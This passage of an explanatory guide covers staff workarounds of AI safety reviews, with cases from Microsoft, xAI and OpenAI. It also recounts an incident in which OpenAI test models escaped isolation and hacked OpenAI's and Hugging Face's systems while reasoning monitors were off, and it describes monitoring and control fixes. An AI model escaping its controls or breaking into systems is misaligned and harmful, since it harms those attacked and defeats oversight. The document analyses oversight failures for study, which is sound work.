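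This test can fail because of normalised deviance, where a group gradually comes to accept a lower standard. NASA's managers might all have passed it, since they shared the lower standard. An investigator at an AI company should therefore ask engineers from another team, as well as the person's own colleagues, whether they would have done the same. If only the colleagues would have, the cause is probably that team's habits or its manager's demands. A person who passes the test isn't to blame, but the practice may still be unsafe.

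The question about alternatives matters most when someone cites a deadline as the reason for a workaround. According to an OpenAI representative's account in the Sun Journal, the representative and company leaders agreed on a "fallback plan" in April 2024, when the time for testing GPT-4o looked tight. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A team with such a plan can't claim that it had to skip the tests to meet the date, but if there was no plan, the people who set the date share responsibility for the skipped tests.

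Hiding a workaround suggests that the person knew it was wrong. Secrecy is weaker evidence at a company that punishes every workaround, because even people with good reasons will keep quiet. Disclosure should count in someone's favour only if it reached a person who could have stopped the release or reversed it in time, because a note in a log that nobody reads does little to protect customers.

Knowing who gained from a workaround and who bore the risk helps the investigator decide how sceptical to be about the earlier answers. A team that saved three weeks by putting users at risk without their knowledge has a stronger motive to say the rule was unclear. Gain and risk don't settle whether there was a breach, since a team can benefit from a reasonable decision. The investigator should ask the same seven questions about any manager who told the team to go ahead.

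### Testing the explanation by prediction

One incident rarely provides enough evidence to tell whether staff worked around a rule because it was badly designed or because their incentives were bad. A year of incidents might, because the two causes would produce different patterns.

| | If the design is at fault | If incentives are at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Which teams bypass review | Most teams that face the rule | Mainly the teams under the greatest pressure to launch |
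| Effect of a longer wait | Bypassing rises | Bypassing changes little |
| Effect of cutting the wait | Bypassing falls | Bypassing persists |

Suppose two companies each release 500 changes in six months, and teams at both bypass review for 12% of them. Both companies then cut the average wait for review from ten days to two. Over the next 500 changes, the bypass rate falls to 4% at Company A but only to 11% at Company B. The invented figures below are split between changes made in the two weeks before a fixed launch date and all other changes.

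| | Bypasses before the cut | Bypasses after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, near a launch | 14 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Company A, at other times | 46 of 400 | 15 of 400 |
| Company A, all changes | 60 of 500 (12%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Company B, near a launch | 42 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Company B, at other times | 18 of 400 | 15 of 400 |
| Company B, all changes | 60 of 500 (12%) | 55 of 500 (11%) |

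At Company A, bypassing was almost as common at quiet times as before a launch, and about two thirds of it stopped once the wait was gone, so waiting was probably the main cause. At Company B, two fifths of the changes near a launch still bypass review even when review takes only two days, so the company should look at its launch dates, its bonuses and whoever approves the schedule.

Chance could easily account for Company B's small improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about three. Company A's fall was probably between five and 11 points. Both ranges treat every change as independent. If a few teams made most of the bypasses, the real uncertainty is larger.

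Clustering of workarounds near a launch isn't enough to show that incentives caused them, because a ten-day wait is also most disruptive when the deadline is a week away. Company B's evidence is stronger because the workarounds still clustered near launches after the wait was cut. This rules out waiting as the main cause, but it doesn't prove that teams put their own interests first. The form might be impossible to complete for certain products, or staff might think that the rule doesn't cover them.

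Company B can test whether teams had a selfish motive for bypassing review. It can mix the bypassed changes with reviewed ones, remove the labels, and ask reviewers who haven't seen any of them which they would have refused. If the reviewers would have refused 30% of the bypassed changes and 8% of the others, the teams were probably avoiding a refusal. If the two figures are similar, that motive is less likely.

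Company A's numbers may also have improved because staff became more careful when managers announced that they were counting bypasses, or because some teams learned to hide them. A company can check for this by shortening the wait for a random half of its teams first and comparing them with the rest. If bypassing falls equally in both halves, the shorter wait wasn't the reason.

The fall from 12% to 4% also does not show that the shorter review is good enough. Suppose ten of the 500 changes contain a serious flaw, bypassed changes are as likely as others to have one, and the old review caught 60% of the flaws in the changes it covered. With 88% of changes going through review, it caught 5.3 flaws on average (10 × 0.88 × 0.6). If Company A shortened the wait by telling reviewers to skip half their checks, and they now catch 30%, the new review catches only 2.9 (10 × 0.96 × 0.3). Customers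 are then less protected, even though staff bypass review less often. To match the old result, the new review would have to catch at least 55% of the flaws in the changes it covers. It would probably do so if the company had removed only the days when nobody was looking at the file.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Roose (2024) reported in The New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had heard that Microsoft started the test without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Kokotajlo alleged that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

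Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its denial, and Shaw said that Bing had run a "small flight", a trial on a limited group of users, in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. He confirmed that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand and said that they received approval later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article has only the original denial, so people still come across it.

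Former OpenAI staff and directors described the episode again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the company's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that the model didn't present a huge risk but that the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. TechCrunch counts the test among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. OpenAI's independent directors had learned of the test informally, according to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), which draws on a book by Keach Hagey.

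Some reports of the trial confuse this test with a later dispute. In *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, former director Tasha McCauley describes a false claim by Altman that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review before a launch in India. GPT-4 Turbo came out in late 2023, a year after the Indian test. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about a similar claim but did not mention India, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). She said Altman had told her that the legal department thought a new model could skip the board, but the company's top lawyer gave her a different account, so she sent the model to the board to be safe. If both reports concern the same model, that review went ahead, whereas Microsoft admits that the Indian test took place without one.

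Some of the seven questions are easier to answer about India than others. Microsoft as a company knew about the board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021, the year before the test. But in his first statement to Roose, Shaw said that a "predecessor" of the board had approved the early 2023 release, so the arrangements in 2022 may have been less settled than Microsoft's response suggests. Microsoft hasn't said whether the Bing staff who ran the trial knew the rule, or whether they thought it covered a small test of an unfinished model.

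It seems Microsoft could have followed the rule. The tests were eventually approved, and Kokotajlo complained that the companies' safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. A long wait for approval is therefore an unlikely excuse, though neither company has published the waiting times. Microsoft could presumably have tested the new Bing with an older model while it waited, or tried the new model on its own staff. The substitution test requires knowing how other Microsoft teams handled small trials that year, and no public information shows this.

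Microsoft handled disclosure badly. According to Kokotajlo, the board found out from reports about users, and the public found out later. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised Microsoft in February 2023 for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India. Microsoft gained early experience with a product it hoped would win users from Google, while people in India bore whatever risk there was. Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, points to a complaint that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release. The chatbot had told this user, "I am beyond your feedback." It is unclear from the post whether the early GPT-4 produced that reply, because Bing mixed its results with others.

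On this evidence, Microsoft probably breached the rule as a company, because it had helped to write the rule, could apparently have followed it, and didn't tell the board in time. We can't say whether any particular employee committed a breach without knowing who approved the trial and what that person had read. The later approval doesn't make the test an exception, because an exception has to be granted before anyone departs from the rule.

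The test also exposed a design weakness in the board's procedure. The board apparently relied on product teams to seek approval, and nothing prevented a team from serving an unapproved model to the public. If Shaw's first denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft also couldn't quickly determine which model it had used in its own test, which would make a rule about particular models hard to enforce.

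Campbell's remark that the model wasn't very dangerous fits with all of this. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, discussed a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo at the trial. Piedmont Exedra reports his view that a board can't accept a launch that skips safety review on a false claim of exemption, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove, and he estimated his fees at $300,000 or more. But the principle is sound, because a company that excuses every bypass that ends well will teach its staff that reviews are optional, which is how the shuttle's safety margin wore away.

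### xAI's unauthorised changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its replies, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and said this person, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction.

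At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt, and Grok began to raise claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims* reports that this was the second time xAI had publicly acknowledged an unauthorised change. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policies, and that someone had bypassed its existing code review for prompt changes.

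xAI said it had investigated thoroughly and reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, but it published few details. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* attributes to the company the explanation that an employee was responsible. xAI didn't disclose who that was, Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved either.

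If xAI's account is accurate, the May change is a clearer breach than the Indian test. A review for prompt changes existed, and a person who circumvents a review usually knows it exists. The approved alternative was to ask for a review, and a political instruction could have waited until a reviewer was available. A competent colleague would be very unlikely to publish it alone in the middle of the night. Users of X bore the consequences and found the problem themselves.

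It isn't publicly known who gained from the change, because xAI hasn't explained the motive or said whether anyone asked for it. If the employee acted alone out of political conviction, that was a breach. If somebody senior ordered the change, that person would be responsible, and calling it "unauthorised" would be misleading. An outside investigator would need the change log, the messages from that night and an interview with the employee to establish which happened.

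The February change is harder to classify. Babuschkin said the employee had thought it would help, and xAI hasn't published the rule that applied to prompts at the time. Someone new to a company may not know that a few lines of text need approval. An investigator applying the substitution test would ask whether other recent hires had made similar edits on their own. If several had, the company's training or access settings were at fault.

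In both incidents, one person could also apparently bypass a control. xAI attributed the February change to one employee's poor fit with its culture, which gave the public no reason to think it had closed the gap, and a similar failure followed within three months. People who distrust blame would predict that sequence, but it isn't conclusive. xAI may have introduced the review between the two incidents, and the person responsible for the second may have found a different way around it.

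xAI's response in May did treat the design as part of the problem. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and to have a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock, Cheddar reports. Publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, provided that the published text is the one Grok is actually running. The additional checks matter more, but outsiders can't see them. That July, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments, American lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had put in place since May. Their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) also asked whether the May update had followed a different process from the company's usual one.

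### When a breach exposes a design flaw

A case like xAI's involves both a breach and a design flaw, and a company that treats the two as alternatives will address only one. The investigator should record separate findings about the person's conduct and the control, and give the second to someone with the power to change the control. Discipline should depend on what the person knew and chose to do. The company needs to fix the control even if the person is blameless, because a malicious employee could use the same gap.

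A rough calculation shows why dealing with the culprit isn't enough. Suppose 200 employees can change a chatbot's instructions without anyone else's approval, and each has a 0.5% chance of misusing that access in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). Dismissing one offender while the other 199 keep their access barely changes the figure. If only ten people had that access, and each was still as likely to misuse it, the chance would be about 5%.

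## Repairing the process with exceptions, automatic checks and routes for warnings

Limiting who can edit a prompt repairs only one control, and a process that staff routinely bypass usually needs several repairs in the right order. Automating a rule that nobody can follow only blocks the work sooner, and punishing workarounds before there is an approved way to get an exception teaches staff to hide their workarounds. The company should therefore start by removing or rewriting the rules that staff can't follow. It can then create a fast way to approve exceptions, make the approved route the easiest one, give someone authority to stop work, and measure again.

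### Rules that staff can't follow

The company should start with the rules that failed the test for a design flaw. For each one, it should ask what harm the rule was meant to prevent and whether something else now prevents it. If the rule no longer serves a purpose, the company can delete it. Otherwise, the company should rewrite it so that teams can follow it even in their busiest weeks.

A rule that requires review of any "significant" change might be easier to use if reworded as "Get a review before you change the model, give the assistant access to new data, or edit its safety instructions. You can release other changes once they pass the automatic tests." Two engineers can test the wording by separately sorting the last 20 changes by whether they need review.

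Before deleting a rule, the company should ask other teams whether they depend on it. The fighter pilots over Iraq, for example, depended on an order that helicopter crews had stopped following. The company should also keep the old rule in force until the new one starts, with exceptions for the cases it doesn't fit.

### Exceptions with a named approver and an end date

Staff will ask for an exception only if getting one is about as quick as a workaround. The engineer who found customers' addresses in other people's letters on a Friday evening needed an answer that night. A company can keep a rota of people who can grant exceptions, and require an answer within an hour if customers are being harmed and within a working day otherwise. The approver should be responsible for the risk that the rule controls, because someone responsible for the launch date has too strong a reason to say yes.

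Here is an invented record for the document assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Complete a privacy review before changing the model |
| Exception | Start using the new model on 12 June, five days before the review ends |
| Why the team can't follow the rule | The supplier gave nine days' notice that it would switch off the old model, and the review takes 14 |
| Possible harm | One customer's text could appear in another customer's document |
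| Temporary safeguards | The assistant can't open stored files, and an automatic test looks for leaks every hour |
| Requested by | The product lead, by name, on 10 June |
| Approved by | The head of privacy, by name, on 11 June at 3.20 p.m. |
| Objection and reply | A reviewer wanted to switch the assistant off until the review ended. The head of privacy judged that blocking access to stored files removed most of the risk |
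| Expires | 17 June at 6 p.m., when the release software switches the assistant off unless the review has approved it |
| Earlier exceptions to this rule | Two in the past 12 months |

The expiry entry matters most. If the assistant kept running after 17 June, the exception would become a permanent approval that nobody had granted. An automatic switch-off is more reliable than a reminder email, which a busy team can ignore. The approver could renew the exception once, but a second renewal should go to whoever is responsible for the rule, who must then change the rule or end the exception.

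### When to change the rule and when to refuse

Suppose the privacy team receives 30 requests for exceptions to this rule in a year. In 24 of them, the supplier gave less notice than the review takes. The approvers granted all 24, and the later reviews found no serious problems. The rule doesn't work when notice is that short, so the company should write the temporary safeguards into it and let teams finish the full review after the switch in such cases.

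The other six requests came from one team that had known its launch date for months. The company should refuse these, because the team could have followed the rule by applying earlier. It should also stop renewing an exception when the team has made no progress on the problem that made it necessary.

Past success is a poor reason to relax a rule against severe harm. After 24 exceptions without a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 12%, by the formula for clean samples. A company might accept that risk for a fault it can quickly reverse, but it shouldn't accept it for a leak of a model's weights, however many requests for exceptions it receives.

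### Making the approved route the easiest

A training course won't do much to stop staff from calling a new model "routine maintenance" if that takes a minute and the approved route takes 40 minutes of forms and a two-day wait. The release software can fill in the model's name, test results and list of changes, then send the request to the right reviewer. New testers can get their own logins on their first day so that they don't have to borrow a colleague's. Staff may stop pasting confidential code into public chatbots if the company gives them a tool approved for that code.

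Making review more convenient won't persuade a team to use it if the team expects a refusal. The company has to prevent that team from bypassing review, for instance by making the release software reject any model without a recorded approval.

### Checks built into release software

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns parts of the EU's AI Act into 43 automatic checks. Some run before a release, some determine whether it can go ahead, and others continue afterwards. Each check leaves a record that names the related legal requirement. The EU has since postponed most of these requirements, which apply to high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the earliest, but a company could write similar checks for its own rules.

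| What software can check | Example | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a document exists | The supplier's summary of its training data is on file | Whether the summary is accurate |
| Whether something has changed | The product's reference documents differ from the set that reviewers assessed | Whether the change matters |
| Whether a test result is good enough | The product resists a required share of attacks | What share to require |
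| Whether people check enough answers | Staff review a required number each day | Whether they read them carefully |

The second kind of check finds documents that were accurate when written but are now out of date. For example, a model card may still report invented facts in 3% of answers after the real rate has climbed to 9%. Paul and Nandy found a similar case in a financial advice chatbot that looks up its answers in 84,000 documents. Over six weeks, staff rebuilt this collection three times, and the rate of invented facts rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model itself had not changed, so a rule that required a new review only after a model change would not have triggered one. The automatic check detected the first rebuild by comparing digital fingerprints of the documents.

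Some legal standards have no number attached. The AI Act requires "appropriate" robustness, so Paul and Nandy have the company state its own threshold:

threshold = the higher of (minimum standard) and (claimed result − accepted drop)

Suppose the documentation claims that a product resists 95% of attacks, the company accepts a drop of three points, and the minimum standard is 90%. The threshold is then 92%, so the software blocks a version that resists only 91%. If the company accepted a drop of ten points, the minimum standard would set the threshold at 90%, and the same version would pass. The software records all three inputs so that an auditor can challenge them. It should also record who changes them, since a team could otherwise raise the accepted drop on launch day.

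### What the evaluation showed

Paul and Nandy compared their checks with manual audits of two products. For the chatbot, both methods found the same eight problems, including that staff reviewed only 50 of its 12,000 daily answers and that nobody had tested it against attacks. When Paul and Nandy tried 200 attacks, 8% got the chatbot to give advice it wasn't supposed to give. For a system that writes marketing text, both methods found the same four problems. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of claims designed to be technically true but misleading.

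The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours, and the automated one took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours examining failures the software had flagged, so most of the saving came from automating the collection of evidence. The checks added about 45 minutes to a release, which is short compared with most of the waits described earlier.

This evidence is promising but thin. Even if the 12 problems were a fair sample, the checks could be missing up to about 22% of the problems that experts would find. It's also unclear whether Paul and Nandy wrote the checks before they knew what the auditors had found, and the 18 hours apparently don't include writing them. Other companies would need to try the checks on products that the checks' designers hadn't seen.

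### Judgements that nobody can code

A precise automatic check can hide a choice about how its terms are defined. The software flagged 50 reviewed answers a day as far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. Reviewing 59 answers would be enough if "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, but staff would need to review about 370 if it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points. Software can apply either definition consistently, but someone has to choose the one that suits the harm the check is meant to catch.

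Paul and Nandy leave several other judgements to people, including whether a product counts as high-risk and how to interpret a disputed legal duty. Their test for bias measures eight features of the text, such as how cautious the advice is, and they accept that it will miss bias in any other form. They also warn that passing the checks could create misplaced confidence. A team could tune its product to resist the 200 known attacks and little else, which would be another form of paper compliance. Keeping some of the tests secret from product teams would help prevent this.

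Software can stop a release that breaks a written rule, but a person still has to decide what to do in cases the rule's writers didn't expect.

### Authority to stop work

Somebody on duty should be able to halt a test, a training run or a release without first persuading the people who want it finished. Stopping makes sense whenever

chance that the alarm is real > cost of stopping / loss avoided

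If stopping costs $100,000 and could avoid a loss of $20 million, it is worth stopping when the chance of that loss is above 0.5%. At exactly 0.5%, 199 out of 200 stops would be false alarms and the policy would still break even. On-call staff won't stop this readily if managers complain about each false alarm, so the company has to say in advance that it won't count a reasonable stop against anyone.

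The company should also decide who can restart the work. That person needs to see every earlier warning about it, because a fault that looks minor on its own may be the third of its kind.

### The Hugging Face incident as a failure of escalation

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

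| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access | The significance of this didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to one of the cybersecurity tests | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found a serious breach of an internal system | They took the system offline and repaired it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
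| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Another security alert came in | Responders began stopping the tests, and connected them to the break-in the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue and more than six weeks after the first sighting. Each response can look reasonable on its own. The test measured hacking skills, so suspicious activity within it may have seemed normal. In early July, responders repaired a security fault. But the people who knew how the models had been behaving and the people handling the incident apparently didn't combine their information, so nobody with authority over the tests saw that the same behaviour kept recurring.

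OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in released products because they would have hidden what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but a weak one for going without monitoring, since software that only watches a model doesn't lower the model's test score. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors of models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing about the incident.

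Employees had reportedly raised the same weakness months before the incident. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by Business Standard, two of them emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no further protections followed. The Times saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than a recollection, but a few emails may not show everything the executives considered.

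If the report is right, the on-call decision of 27 June was only part of the failure, because OpenAI's leaders had already heard that monitoring was too weak and had prioritized the schedule. Disciplining whoever was on call would not address the leaders' choice.

### OpenAI's account and its promised changes

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the shorter summary that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated warnings, along with faults in training and security, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

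| Promised change | Weakness it addresses | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | No such monitoring ran on these tests | Compare the list of runs with the monitoring logs |
| Pause the work if responders to a severe alert can't show within 30 minutes that it is false | On-call staff let the test continue | Time the responses to real alerts and unannounced drills |
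| Build a tool that can halt tests of a given type across the company | Responders need a fast and reliable way to stop every affected test | Stop a harmless set of tests and look for any still running |
| Define which signals staff must escalate, and to which teams | The May sighting didn't inform the July response | Give staff old signals without the outcome and see whom they contact |
| Specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Tests resumed while the wider problem remained | Read the restart decisions and the warnings attached to them |

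The 30-minute rule is the most important of these for on-call staff, because it makes stopping the default when they are unsure. But it might not have changed the decision of 27 June. Responders had traced the activity to a known test, and someone could have closed the alert as a false alarm for that reason. OpenAI therefore needs to define a false alarm as harmless activity, not just activity from a known source. Its planned list of signals would help, since it includes attempts to get around a boundary, even during a test.

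Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of training on models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Stopping one test in June would have been far less disruptive, though nobody could have been sure of that then.

OpenAI's planned rewrite of its rules needs scrutiny. Experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy was supposed to require a temporary halt. Before it replaces the old rules, OpenAI could answer these experts by publishing what those rules would have required for these models.

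Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's account. OpenAI voluntarily invited METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. But Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that three researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million messages. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the activity. Their work can't establish who knew what in May or why the information went no further.

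Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Such a log could have put the May and June signals in one place, but someone would have needed to be assigned to read it.

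### What makes a warning usable

A warning needs a named recipient who can act on it. The two employees apparently found people with enough power, but those people also wanted the models released on time. A better recipient would be a senior person who has no launch target and can order a pause. Staff also need a second contact in case the first is away or involved in the problem.

Whoever receives a warning should have a deadline for replying, such as two working days, or an hour if a risky test is already running. If they miss it, the warning should go automatically to the next person in line. A promise to "take concerns seriously" sets no deadline, so a company can leave a warning unanswered for months without breaking that promise.

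Anyone who overrules a warning should write down why. The executives reportedly answered by talking about the schedule and didn't address whether the tests were safe without more monitoring. A useful reply to the two employees might have been "We will run the tests without extra monitoring because the models can't reach the internet. We will stop if we see any sign that they can." The assumption about internet access would have been wrong, but staff could have checked it, and the sighting in late May would have disproved it.

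Recipients will reject most warnings, often correctly. If they record their reasons, the company can check after a year which rejections were mistaken and whether the same person made them.

People will use a route for warnings only if it doesn't endanger their jobs. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

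Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline. Anonymity helps, but in a team of five the content of a warning often reveals who sent it. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, although late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

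Retaliation is hard to prove, because a company can nearly always point to another reason for dismissing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee and had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the accusation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

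A company could reduce this doubt by having someone outside management review any dismissal of a person who raised a safety warning in the previous year. The reviewer would check whether the company had treated others the same way for the same conduct. The review wouldn't and shouldn't protect staff who really had broken a rule.

Finally, staff need a way to raise warnings outside the company when its leaders are the problem, perhaps with a regulator or an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. The company should put in writing what staff can share with each of them. Otherwise an employee may share more than is allowed without realizing it.

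### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An early article, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. The researchers then published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. They said they feared the dismissals, and how OpenAI had talked about them, would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

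OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press, in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), noted that OpenAI did not give more specifics.

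Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Koch (2026) makes the critics' case most fully in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They say that Wang accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible, and reported it within minutes. OpenAI reportedly told Balesni that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

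Koch and the other two writers also note that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed an agreement with the White House that committed companies to working with an outside evaluator. They argue that if companies can dismiss the employees who deal with evaluators, evaluators will learn only what companies want them to know. The writers help AI whistleblowers and so aren't neutral, but this argument doesn't depend on whether the three dismissed researchers were innocent.

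OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, such as details of an unrepaired security flaw that could help an attacker. An employee who has permission to discuss one investigation with METR doesn't have permission to share everything they know. OpenAI also dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals could reflect consistent enforcement of a confidentiality rule or repeated pressure on safety staff.

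The public evidence doesn't settle whether the three committed a breach. An investigator would need the policy in force at the time, the written limits on each person's outside contacts, and the material they shared. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, dismissal seems a harsh response to an accident that she disclosed at once, and it would discourage others from disclosing theirs. OpenAI could show any evidence of something worse to an independent reviewer without publishing it.

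### Measuring again

After making these repairs, preferably in a few teams first, the company should repeat its original measurements of waiting time, serious flaws and workarounds before it changes the remaining teams. It also needs some new measurements.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Exceptions still in use after their end date | Any at all |
| Time to decide on an exception | Teams act before the answer arrives |
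| Time from a severe alert to a pause | Drills go well in office hours and badly at night |
| Warnings answered by the deadline | The answers arrive on time but give no reason |

Drills are necessary because severe alerts should be rare, but a few successes don't prove much. If responders pause the work in time in nine of 12 drills, their true success rate could plausibly be from 43% to 95%. The three failures are probably more useful than the percentage, since each may reveal a missing phone number or a responder who thought they needed permission.

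The number of warnings from staff is the hardest figure to interpret, because a fall could mean that the company has fixed its problems or that staff are afraid to report them. The company can compare this figure with the number of problems that outsiders and automatic monitors find. If that number holds steady while warnings from staff drop by half, people have probably stopped speaking up, and an anonymous survey can help find out why.
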